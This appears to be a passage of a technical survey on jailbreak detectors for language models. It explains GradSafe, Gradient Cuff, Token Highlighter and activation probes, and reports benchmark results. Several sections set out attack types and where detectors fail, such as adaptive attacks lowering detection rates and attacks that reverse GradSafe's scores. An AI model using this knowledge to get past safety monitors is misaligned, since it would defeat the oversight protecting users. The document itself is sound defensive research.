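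For each slice s, GradSafe averages the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to get a reference, rₛ. It then compares all four prompts with this reference by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It keeps a slice if the average similarity of the unsafe prompts exceeds that of the safe prompts by more than 1.

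The table shows this for three invented slices with two numbers each. Real slices have thousands.

| Slice | Unsafe gradients | Reference | Average similarity, unsafe | Safe gradients | Average similarity, safe | Gap | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4), (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.99 | (−1, 0), (0, −2) | −0.71 | 1.70 | yes |
| B | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 0.00 | 0.71 | no |
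| C | (1, 0), (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.00 | (0, 1), (−3, 4) | −0.30 | 1.30 | yes |

Slice B shows why the required gap must be large. Its two unsafe gradients are perpendicular, yet each has a similarity of 0.71 with their average. Unrelated gradients in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a gap of about 0.7 can arise without any shared pattern. This may be why 56% of Llama 2's row slices and 73% of its column slices have a gap above 0.5. Only 12% of rows and 3.5% of columns have a gap above 1, about 200,000 slices in all. Since no similarity can exceed 1, the safe gradients in these slices must, on average, point away from the reference.

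To score a new prompt, GradSafe computes its gradient gₛ(x) for every slice in the kept set K and averages the similarities:

score(x) = (1/|K|) Σₛ cos( gₛ(x), rₛ )

GradSafe flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25. Suppose a new prompt has the gradient (2, 0) in slice A and (3, −4) in slice C. The similarities are 0.71 and 0.60, so the score is 0.65 and it flags the prompt. A prompt with the gradients (1, −1) and (−4, 3) in the same slices has similarities of 0 and −0.80 and a score of −0.40, so it passes.

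### How well the two versions of GradSafe work

The version described so far, GradSafe-Zero, needs no training beyond the four reference prompts. Xie and colleagues tested it on ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot, and on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. Their main measure was AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against detection rate. GradSafe-Zero reached 0.755 on ToxicChat and 0.936 on XSTest, compared with 0.635 and 0.889 for the first Llama Guard, which is also based on Llama 2.

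At the 0.25 threshold, GradSafe-Zero caught 66.7% of the unsafe ToxicChat messages, and 75.3% of its flags were correct. Llama Guard had about the same precision but caught only 39.6%. On XSTest, GradSafe-Zero caught 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts and, judging by its published precision, wrongly flagged about 32 of the 250 safe ones. GPT-4, given only an instruction to judge the prompt, did slightly better on XSTest.

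These are good results for a detector that uses four examples, but they mostly concern plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. XSTest's prompts are short and undisguised, and only some of the unsafe messages in ToxicChat are jailbreaks. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably.

GradSafe's performance also depends on which unsafe reference prompts it uses. When Xie and colleagues drew two at random from a pool of ten, the AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, so an unlucky pair could put GradSafe below Llama Guard. Using all ten gave 0.932. Changing the safe reference prompts made almost no difference.

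The second version, GradSafe-Adapt, replaces the plain average with a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each slice's similarity from labelled prompts. Trained on ToxicChat's training half, it reached an AUPRC of 0.816 on the test half. With a fifth of that training data, it did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it. At a fixed threshold, F1 rose only from 0.707 to 0.725. With about 200,000 weights and only about 5,000 training prompts, the regression can easily learn quirks of ToxicChat.

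### What gradients cost

GradSafe needs little computation compared with a multi-agent screen. It runs a forward and a backward pass, which together take up to about 8.4 trillion operations for a 200-token prompt on Llama 2. A guard model of the same size needs about a third as many. An operator could in principle reuse the protected model's own forward pass, but GradSafe puts its own instruction before the prompt and needs intermediate results that ordinary serving software discards.

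Memory is the larger problem. The matrices that GradSafe examines hold about 6.5 billion parameters, and a full gradient has one number for each. At two bytes per number, the gradient takes up 13 gigabytes, about as much as the model itself. Keeping only the selected slices reduces the stored reference to around 2 gigabytes, assuming slices of average length. It also improves accuracy. When Xie and colleagues compared whole gradients instead, AUPRC on ToxicChat fell to 0.633.

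Handling many users at once is also awkward. Training software normally adds up the gradients of all the texts in a batch, but a detector needs a separate gradient for each prompt. An operator therefore has to process prompts one by one or find memory for several gradients, while a guard model can check a large batch in one pass.

### Gradient Cuff

A jailbreak often works only some of the time. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from the observation that a model may refuse a malicious prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, because it picks each token partly at random. They define the refusal loss of a prompt as

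φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model refuses. Despite its name, the refusal loss is therefore the probability of an answer. Nobody can compute it directly, so Gradient Cuff samples N replies and checks each for stock phrases of refusal. With Yᵢ = 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, the estimate is

f(x) = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ

In the first stage, Gradient Cuff flags the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5, which means that the protected model refused in more than half of its replies.

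The second stage checks how sensitive f is to small changes in the prompt. A backward pass can't compute this gradient, because sampling a token and searching for a phrase are all-or-nothing steps. Hu and colleagues estimate it from differences instead. At the model's input, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient Cuff draws a random vector uᵢ, adds a small multiple μuᵢ to the embedding of every token, and samples N more replies. After P such changes, the estimate is

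g(x) = Σᵢ [ ( f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x) ) / μ ] uᵢ

and Gradient Cuff flags the prompt if the length of g(x) is above a threshold. The main tests used μ = 0.02 and N = P = 10.

Suppose the model refuses a jailbreak once in ten replies, so f = 0.9. After a small change to the embeddings, it refuses six times in ten, so f = 0.4. The difference divided by μ is −25, a large contribution to g. If the model answers a harmless question every time, both before and after the change, f stays at 1 and the contribution is zero. The estimate is coarse because with ten replies f can only change in steps of 0.1, so a single reply that differs by chance shifts the result by 5. Hu and colleagues therefore calibrated the threshold on real harmless prompts, so that the two stages together would flag at most 5% of them.

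The first stage takes N replies and the second takes NP, so the total is

N + NP = N(P + 1)

or 110 replies with the standard settings. If an operator can afford only some of these, more changes to the embeddings are a better use of them than more replies to each version. When Hu and colleagues went from 10 replies to 40, extra changes raised the detection rate by 13.7 percentage points and extra replies raised it by 2.6.

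### Which attacks Gradient Cuff catches

Hu and colleagues tested how well Gradient Cuff protects the chat version of Llama 2 7B and a related model, Vicuna 7B, by applying six types of attack to 100 harmful requests. The table compares its detection rates with those of Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. Gradient Cuff flagged 2.2% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 3.4% with Vicuna, while Llama Guard 2 flagged 4.0%.

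| Attack type | Llama 2: Gradient Cuff | Llama 2: Llama Guard 2 | Vicuna: Gradient Cuff | Vicuna: Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of tokens | 98.8% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 73.0% |
| Readable prompt from an automated search | 84.2% | 96.0% | 49.2% | 83.0% |
| Prompt written by another model, method 1 | 77.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% | 73.0% |
| Prompt written by another model, method 2 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 57.0% | 88.0% |
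| Re-encoded request | 80.2% | 4.0% | 100.0% | 49.0% |
| Translated request | 94.6% | 98.0% | 81.1% | 97.5% |
| Average | 88.3% | 76.0% | 74.3% | 77.3% |

The averages depend heavily on the re-encoded requests. Without them, Gradient Cuff and Llama Guard 2 both score about 90% when the protected model is Llama 2, but Llama Guard 2 leads by 83% to 69% when it is Vicuna. Catching re-encoded requests may also matter little here, because small models from this period often could not decode them. The harmless prompts were ordinary questions to chatbots, so the test doesn't show whether Gradient Cuff would also flag a harmless message in the same encoding.

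These rates count every prompt that ended in a refusal, including those the model would have refused without a detector. Vicuna alone refused 23.3% of the attacks. Adding only Gradient Cuff's first stage raised this to 29.6%, so the second stage accounted for most of the rise to 74.3%. Extra computation alone does not explain the improvement, because SmoothLLM, a defence that alters characters in copies of the prompt and combines the replies, also used 110 copies per prompt but reached only 41.3%.

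In a further test, the attacker revised prompts in response to Gradient Cuff's verdicts. On Vicuna, the detection rate for one type of model-written attack fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. The rate changed by at most about five percentage points for every other combination of attack and model that Hu and colleagues tried. Their adaptive version of the optimised string failed because it could not bring the gradient below the threshold. Xie and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks against GradSafe, although they expected publishing it might lead to some.

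### What 110 replies cost

With Vicuna on one data-centre GPU, a query took 0.41 seconds with no detector and 4.59 seconds with Gradient Cuff. Peak memory rose from 26 to 42 gigabytes. In a similar test with Llama 2, the 110 replies took only 11 times as long as one, because the GPU had spare capacity to generate them in parallel. A busy service already uses that capacity to process other users' queries, so its GPU time per query would rise much closer to 110 times, apart from any work the replies can share.

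Gradient Cuff needs only ten replies for a prompt that its first stage flags, which took 0.97 seconds in the Llama 2 test. But harmless prompts rarely get refusals, so almost all of them go through both stages. Ordinary users' prompts therefore need the most computation, as they do with GuardrailAgent. A cascade would help by sending Gradient Cuff only the prompts that a probe or a small classifier flags as suspicious.

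Gradient Cuff may also exceed its 5% target for false alarms on some kinds of harmless prompt. On a benchmark of exam questions, Llama 2 answered 37.8% correctly with Gradient Cuff and 41.1% with a perplexity filter. Neither detector changes the answers to prompts it lets through, so Gradient Cuff probably rejected more of the questions.

Gradient Cuff needs no backward pass, but like GradSafe it does need access to the model's internals, in this case the embeddings.

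### Token Highlighter

Token Highlighter uses a backward pass to reduce the influence of certain words in a prompt. According to the description in *Dagger Behind Smile* (2025), a study that tested it as a defence, it starts from the probability of a fixed agreeable reply y, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The influence of token i, with embedding xᵢ, is the length of the gradient for that embedding:

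influence(i) = ‖ ∇ₓᵢ ln p(y | x) ‖

Token Highlighter ranks the prompt's tokens by influence and multiplies the embeddings of a fixed top share by a factor β between 0 and 1. The model then answers the modified prompt. *Attention Slipping* (2025), another study that ran it for comparison, used the top 25% of tokens and β = 0.5. In a 40-token prompt, this would halve the embeddings of the ten most influential tokens.

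This gradient is much smaller than GradSafe's because it covers only the input. A 40-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per embedding has about 164,000 values, which take up a third of a megabyte at two bytes each. The backward pass also needs less compute, roughly as much as one more forward pass, since it can skip the gradients of the parameters. But Token Highlighter doesn't classify prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. It softens a quarter of every prompt, harmless or not, so its errors lead to worse answers instead of false alarms.

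### What a reviewer can learn from a gradient

A high GradSafe score means that making the reply "Sure" more likely would change certain parameters in much the same way for the new prompt as for two unsafe reference prompts. A reviewer can't learn from the score what is dangerous about the message, because GradSafe gives no category of harm. An engineer could list the parameter slices that contributed most to the score, but there are about 200,000 of them and none has a known meaning.

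Xie and colleagues suggest that the selected parameters are the ones responsible for the model's safety training. An unsafe prompt paired with "Sure" would then give a gradient that works against this training, whatever the prompt is about. In support, they report that GradSafe had an AUPRC of only 0.574 on XSTest with Llama 2 before its chat training, where random guessing would get about 0.44. However, chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. In another test, the reply "I'm sorry" worked nearly as well as "Sure", with an AUPRC of 0.914, while the neutral reply "I" reached only 0.687. The gradient seems to be useful when the reply clearly commits the model to helping or refusing.

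These results could also arise if the score mostly reflects how inclined the model is to refuse. If so, a jailbreak that removes this inclination might also lower the score. Researchers could test this by comparing prompts that are equally harmful but that the model refuses at different rates. Xie and colleagues did not publish such a comparison.

Gradient Cuff's verdicts are easier to put into words. A reviewer could learn that the model answered the original prompt nine times out of ten but refused most of the slightly altered versions, and could read the replies. The refusals may mention the harm, but they come from a language model, so their stated reasons need the same caution as a guard model's. A flag may also just mean that the model is unsure how to answer, which could easily happen with a harmless question on a sensitive subject.

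The tokens that Token Highlighter marks look most like an explanation, since a reviewer can see them in the prompt. But Token Highlighter marks the same share of tokens in every prompt, even a request for a cake recipe. Influence also measures only the size of a token's effect, because taking the gradient's length discards the direction. A marked word may therefore make an agreeable reply more likely, as a jailbreak's disguise does, or less likely, as the name of a weapon probably does.

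A researcher can test the marks by softening the marked tokens and checking whether the model refuses. The researcher should then repeat the test with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, because damaging any quarter of a prompt may stop an attack. If only the marked tokens have this effect, the attack depends on them as a group, but a person would still have to judge whether those words were harmful.

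### Unseen attacks on models that read images

The most detailed tests of GradSafe on unseen attacks use models that accept images along with text. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares GradSafe with other detectors on three such models, using five types of attack. Three of the attacks change how the request appears in the text and the image. The other two make small calculated changes to the image's pixels, and one of them also adds a piece of text.

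The Learning to Detect method trains a linear probe at each layer of the model on 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful examples. A small network then learns to reproduce the sequence of probe scores for harmless inputs, and the method flags any input whose sequence the network reproduces badly. The training data contains no jailbreaks. HiddenDetect also compares the model's activations with words typical of refusals. JailGuard has the model answer eight altered copies of the input and flags the input if the answers differ too much.

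The results may not carry over to text-only models. Pixel attacks have no counterpart in text, and the two kinds of model may process harm differently. Liang and colleagues' probes passed 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, while probes on text-only models typically need about ten layers. GradSafe may also have been at a disadvantage because it used its usual reference prompts, which contain no images.

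Each cell in the table gives the average AUROC over the five attack types for each of two sets of harmless inputs, followed by the time per query. The second set, MM-Vet2, contains more complex questions about images.

| Detector | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe-Zero | 0.730 / 0.608; 0.85 s | 0.953 / 0.940; 0.87 s | 0.755 / 0.637; 1.08 s |
| HiddenDetect | 0.867 / 0.807; 0.67 s | 0.676 / 0.816; 0.86 s | 0.941 / 0.820; 0.39 s |
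| JailGuard | 0.729 / 0.481; 15.22 s | 0.526 / 0.418; 21.24 s | 0.737 / 0.600; 16.39 s |
| Learning to Detect | 1.000 / 0.980; 0.25 s | 1.000 / 0.982; 0.62 s | 1.000 / 0.968; 0.34 s |

GradSafe was much faster than JailGuard, which has to generate several answers, but slower than both activation-based detectors on every model. Its time on Qwen2.5-VL also understates the compute it used, because it needed the memory of four GPUs, while the other detectors ran on one.

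GradSafe's accuracy varied greatly with the model and the attack. Against the attack that combines changed pixels with added text, it had an AUROC of 0.97 on Qwen2.5-VL but only 0.06 on LLaVA, where the attacks nearly always scored lower than harmless inputs. We would expect this if the score reflects the model's inclination to refuse and the attack suppresses that inclination, but Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Operators could flag low scores instead if they knew of the reversal, but they would not know of it for an attack they had never seen.

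Training did not reliably fix the problem. Liang and colleagues also tested GradSafe-Adapt, which they trained on the text messages in ToxicChat, and concluded that it generalises poorly to unseen attacks. On Qwen2.5-VL, its average AUROC was 0.854, down from 0.953 for GradSafe-Zero, and for one attack type AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.357. But on CogVLM, the average rose from 0.755 to 0.892. GradSafe-Adapt's published figures for LLaVA match GradSafe-Zero's to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. These results show that training on one collection can badly damage detection of an unfamiliar attack, but they do not show that it usually does so.

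Another version of the study, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports results at a 1% false-alarm rate, using six attack types and harmless inputs from MM-Vet2. On average, GradSafe caught 9% of attacks on LLaVA, 65% on Qwen2.5-VL and 18% on CogVLM, while Learning to Detect caught 49%, 76% and 72%. However, Learning to Detect caught none of the attacks that scramble a request across text and image on any model, despite an AUROC of at least 0.88. GradSafe caught all of these attacks on CogVLM. An operator might therefore benefit from using both detectors, but would need enough memory to run GradSafe.

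### Representational Contrastive Scoring

Learning to Detect treats anything unlike its harmless training data as suspicious, which could cause false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) found this fault in JailDAM, an earlier detector trained only on harmless inputs. When the test included medical images and plain text instructions, JailDAM's precision fell from 95% to 57%. Liang and colleagues, who developed Learning to Detect, tested it with questions about art, computer science and mathematics, which scored well below the average for attacks.

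Representational Contrastive Scoring instead uses both harmless and harmful examples. It takes the activations of the prompt's last token at a middle layer, and a small trained network reduces them to 256 numbers. The detector then computes

score(x) = distance to harmless examples − distance to harmful examples

An unfamiliar harmless input may be far from both groups, and the two distances then largely cancel out. One version measures the distance to the nearest cluster in each group, and the other to the 50th-nearest example.

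The study trained the detector on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful inputs. The test inputs came from other datasets, except for 150 attacks that came from a collection used in training but were of a type excluded from it. On LLaVA, the cluster version had an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.901 for HiddenDetect, 0.778 for JailGuard and 0.754 for GradSafe. GradSafe caught 96.9% of harmful inputs but flagged 64.9% of harmless ones, while the cluster version caught 97.2% and flagged 15.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the new detector because it learned from far more examples than GradSafe's four prompts.

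GradSafe scored 0.720 on Qwen2.5-VL, far below the 0.953 that Liang and colleagues measured on the same model. The newer test included harmless text prompts with alarming words, which may explain much of the difference. JailGuard scored lower still on this model, at 0.440. It missed some attacks because they succeeded with every altered copy, so the answers did not differ. It also rotated pictures, which changed the model's answers to harmless questions and caused false alarms.

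Representational Contrastive Scoring added 0.026 to 0.036 seconds to a forward pass of 0.64 seconds. It failed to detect attacks that build up over several turns when its training data contained no such attacks. After the researchers added five to ten examples, detection improved greatly, and precision on the original datasets remained reliable.

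## Testing probes on datasets they were not trained on

Researchers often test a probe on prompts from the same datasets as its training examples. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, splits WildJailbreak, a collection of 261,000 prompts, into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

### Why a random split flatters a detector

Even when the training and test sets have no prompts in common, prompts from the same dataset tend to be similar in length, format and phrasing. Many datasets also contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies such a dataset is enough to determine the correct label.

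Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 harmful prompts, 950 of them commands with no question mark, and 1,000 harmless prompts, 900 of them questions. A classifier that flags every prompt without a question mark is right about 1,850 of the 2,000, or 92.5%. Testing on a random split doesn't reveal that the classifier relies on question marks, because the test part has the same pattern. On a new harmful dataset in which 800 of 1,000 prompts are questions, the classifier catches only 200. On a new harmless dataset with 700 commands, such as requests for recipes, it raises 700 false alarms.

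Cross-validation, as usually done, doesn't test a probe on datasets it wasn't trained on. Researchers shuffle all the prompts into five parts and test on each part after training on the other four. This gives a more precise estimate, but every part contains prompts from every dataset.

The prompts in a dataset can share content as well as style. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one published set of attacks all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the string of tokens added to it. A classifier could detect every attack in the set by recognising that request. The researchers built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

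### What simple probes learned

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind the *SoK* survey) trained probes on seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the activations of the prompt's last token. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless.

They then trained probes on harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three new datasets. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only harmless ones. The table gives the accuracy for two of the models.

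| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 89.8% |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss as 15 to 99 percentage points. Across all seven models, it was 56 to 99 points on the harmful datasets but only 4 to 21 on Dolly. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, regardless of their content. An operator might not notice this failure, because the detector would raise few false alarms.

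The choice of datasets probably made the failure worse. Alpaca consists mostly of commands and ForbiddenQuestions of questions, so a probe could learn to associate questions with harm and miss AdvBench's harmful requests, which are commands. These accuracy figures also depend on a fixed threshold. On the new data, harmful prompts may still have scored higher than harmless ones, but with nearly all scores below the threshold. If so, a new threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy.

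Several further experiments looked at what the probes had learned:

- **Word counts.** A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, usually above 95%. The familiar test was therefore easy to pass without any understanding of harm.
- **Harmless rewrites.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt and kept its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts.
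- **Paraphrases.** GPT-4o then reworded the harmless rewrites, and false alarms fell to between 0% and 17%.
- **Alarming words.** On harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process, the false-alarm rate was 40% to 80%.

The rewrites are the strongest evidence because they change the harm without changing the form. The paraphrases are harder to interpret because these probes let through most unfamiliar text, so they might have let through any prompt that GPT-4o had reworded, harmful or not. Also paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would show whether the probes could still detect harm in a new form.

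Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on new data, and two other kinds of classifier also flagged most of the harmless rewrites. But when the researchers asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset tested. So these models could recognise the harm, even though the probes had not learned to detect it from the models' activations.

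These were plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and each probe was trained on only two datasets of at most 500 prompts each. A probe trained on more varied data should be less likely to rely on the style of one dataset.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A probe may also learn to detect the topic of harmful prompts instead of the harm. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this with pairs of requests that have the same topic and a similar form. One request might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand.

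Schwarz trained probes for five models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from ordinary datasets. The probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful prompts, they flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which also contain alarming words. A detector that does well on XSTest may therefore still flag harmless requests from security professionals.

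Yet the probes had learned more than vocabulary. Classifiers based on words and short strings of letters scored 0.976 to 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs, close to guessing. The probes scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of pairs. However, their scores reflected both topic and harm, and varied so much between topics that a single threshold was unworkable.

Training on such pairs largely solved the problem. AUROC on held-out pairs was 0.980 to 0.995 for the three models Schwarz tested this way. The pairs probably still contained some telltale wording, because word-based classifiers trained on them reached about 0.95.

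### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran a larger test on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless text such as office emails. Six datasets contain only harmful prompts, and five contain only harmless ones. Fomin merged two datasets that use the same password game, leaving 17 for the main experiment.

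The method, leave-one-dataset-out testing, trains a new probe for each dataset. If D₁ to D₁₇ are the datasets, the result for dataset i is

resultᵢ = performance on Dᵢ of a probe trained on every dataset except Dᵢ

Each probe is a logistic regression on the activations of the last token in the user's message, so training 17 of them takes little time. The next table compares this method with ordinary cross-validation. One point is 0.01 AUROC.

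| Protected model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

With Llama, a harmless prompt scored above an attack in 0.4% of comparisons under cross-validation and in 8.8% when the probe had not been trained on the dataset. Part of this increase may come from combining the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the combined ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own prompts well.

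The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The Llama probes caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench. Their overall accuracy was 79% on the WildJailbreak sample and related prompts, but they caught only 56% of a collection of jailbreaks in several languages. False alarm rates ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17% on the office emails. Results for one model also did not predict those for another. The Llama probe caught 99% of the injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the smaller Qwen probe caught none.

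Fomin also withheld whole categories of attack from training, which removes similar datasets too. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, because training on either AdvBench or HarmBench had helped the probe on the other. Accuracy on the jailbreak datasets barely changed, from 70.8% to 69.8%, so training on one collection of jailbreaks had apparently done little to help the probe on the other. Hawkins and colleagues' classifier had done much better on types left out of training, but most of their jailbreaks came from one collection.

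Probes still compared well with text detectors on some attacks. Each pair of rows below compares a text detector with the Llama probe at the same false-alarm rate on harmless datasets. "Hidden instructions" are prompt injections in emails, documents and similar material.

| Detector | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Hidden instructions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
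| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

Prompt Guard 2 was much better on jailbreaks when false alarms had to be very rare, while the probe beat Llama Guard when more false alarms were allowed. The text detectors' developers may have trained them on some of these public datasets, so some of the test data may not have been new to them. The judge's result depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. With other wordings, it caught between 23.5% and 93% of hidden instructions, but the wording that caught 93% also led it to flag 18.9% of harmless prompts.

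Part of the drop in performance on new datasets may come from the way probes use the model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and gave the probe the activations at the end of that instruction. The model reuses its stored results for the message, so it only has to process the 29 extra tokens. The instruction is then discarded and doesn't affect the answer.

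David and Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out testing on 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks. Asking the model for meaningful labels raised average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised AUROC nearly as much. But with false alarms limited to 1%, the meaningful labels raised the average detection rate on Llama from 31% to 51%, while the meaningless ones lowered it to about 22%. The gain fits the earlier finding that models can identify harmful requests when asked, but they do not claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

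### Finding shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder

A shortcut is a feature that helps a classifier on its training datasets but isn't reliably connected to harm. To test whether the activations could support shortcuts, Fomin trained a classifier to identify each prompt's source dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a similar warning sign in an early-layer probe, which separated two harmless collections better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

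A list of the probe's largest weights would not reveal its shortcuts, because single activations are so hard to interpret. Fomin therefore trained a probe on the features from a sparse autoencoder, the option mentioned earlier for making probes easier to analyse. The autoencoder's first half computes

z = σ(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are learned numbers, and σ sets most of the results to zero. The second half tries to reconstruct h from z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, which encourages each feature to represent one recognisable pattern. The autoencoder for Llama turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for a typical token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

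Fomin then measured how much each of the probe's weights depended on any one dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all datasets in training, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Two invented features show how this works.

| Feature | Weight, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to ignore rules | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
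| Email heading | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The email heading seemed to indicate an attack only because of dataset B. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

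Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, so they would look suspicious in a simple check. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts, so they looked like real signs of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was left out.

A feature with low retention isn't always an artefact. Six of the shortcuts depended on the main password-extraction dataset. Without that dataset, a feature for requests to reveal a password would lose much of its weight, because few other training prompts would contain such requests, but it would still be a sensible sign of that attack.

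The shortcuts alone do not explain the drop on new datasets. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe changed average AUROC by only 0.1 points, since other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that they cause the drop. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset evidently also carry information about attacks, so a developer can't simply delete them. None of seven attempted remedies improved accuracy on new datasets by more than 0.7 points.

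### Explanations that reveal the wrong reason

For one prompt, feature j contributes its activity times its weight, zⱼwⱼ, to the probe's score. These contributions add up to the score, so a list of the largest ones is faithful in a way that a guard model's written reasons may not be. But if the email heading is at the top of the list, a reviewer can see that the probe flagged the message for a bad reason.

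Fomin's proposed correction multiplies each contribution by the feature's retention:

corrected contribution = zⱼ × wⱼ × rⱼ

Suppose an email heading contributes 6.0 to a score and has a retention of 0.1, while a request to ignore rules contributes 4.0 and has a retention of 0.9. Multiplying each contribution by its retention gives 0.6 and 3.6, so the request moves to the top. In a test on 1,000 prompts, this correction changed which features were in the top 20 for 98.1% of the prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, and their replacements averaged 0.990. The formula favors features with high retention, so a difference of this kind was inevitable, and the test doesn't show that the new lists are more useful to people. Fomin leaves that question for later work.

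The correction also changes only the explanation, not the probe's score, which still includes the full 6.0 from the email heading. A reviewer who saw only the corrected list might think the probe had relied on the request to ignore rules. The corrected list helps identify features likely to matter on other datasets, but investigating a false alarm also requires the original contributions. Showing both lists with the retention values would avoid the confusion.

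Fomin's example of an uncorrected explanation shows how much judgement these lists require. The probe gave a role-play jailbreak in plain English a score of 0.896. The two largest contributions came from features described as toxic role-play and harmful AI responses, which seem reasonable. The third came from a feature described as non-English text or encoding, so either the description is wrong or the probe responded to something that wasn't in the prompt.

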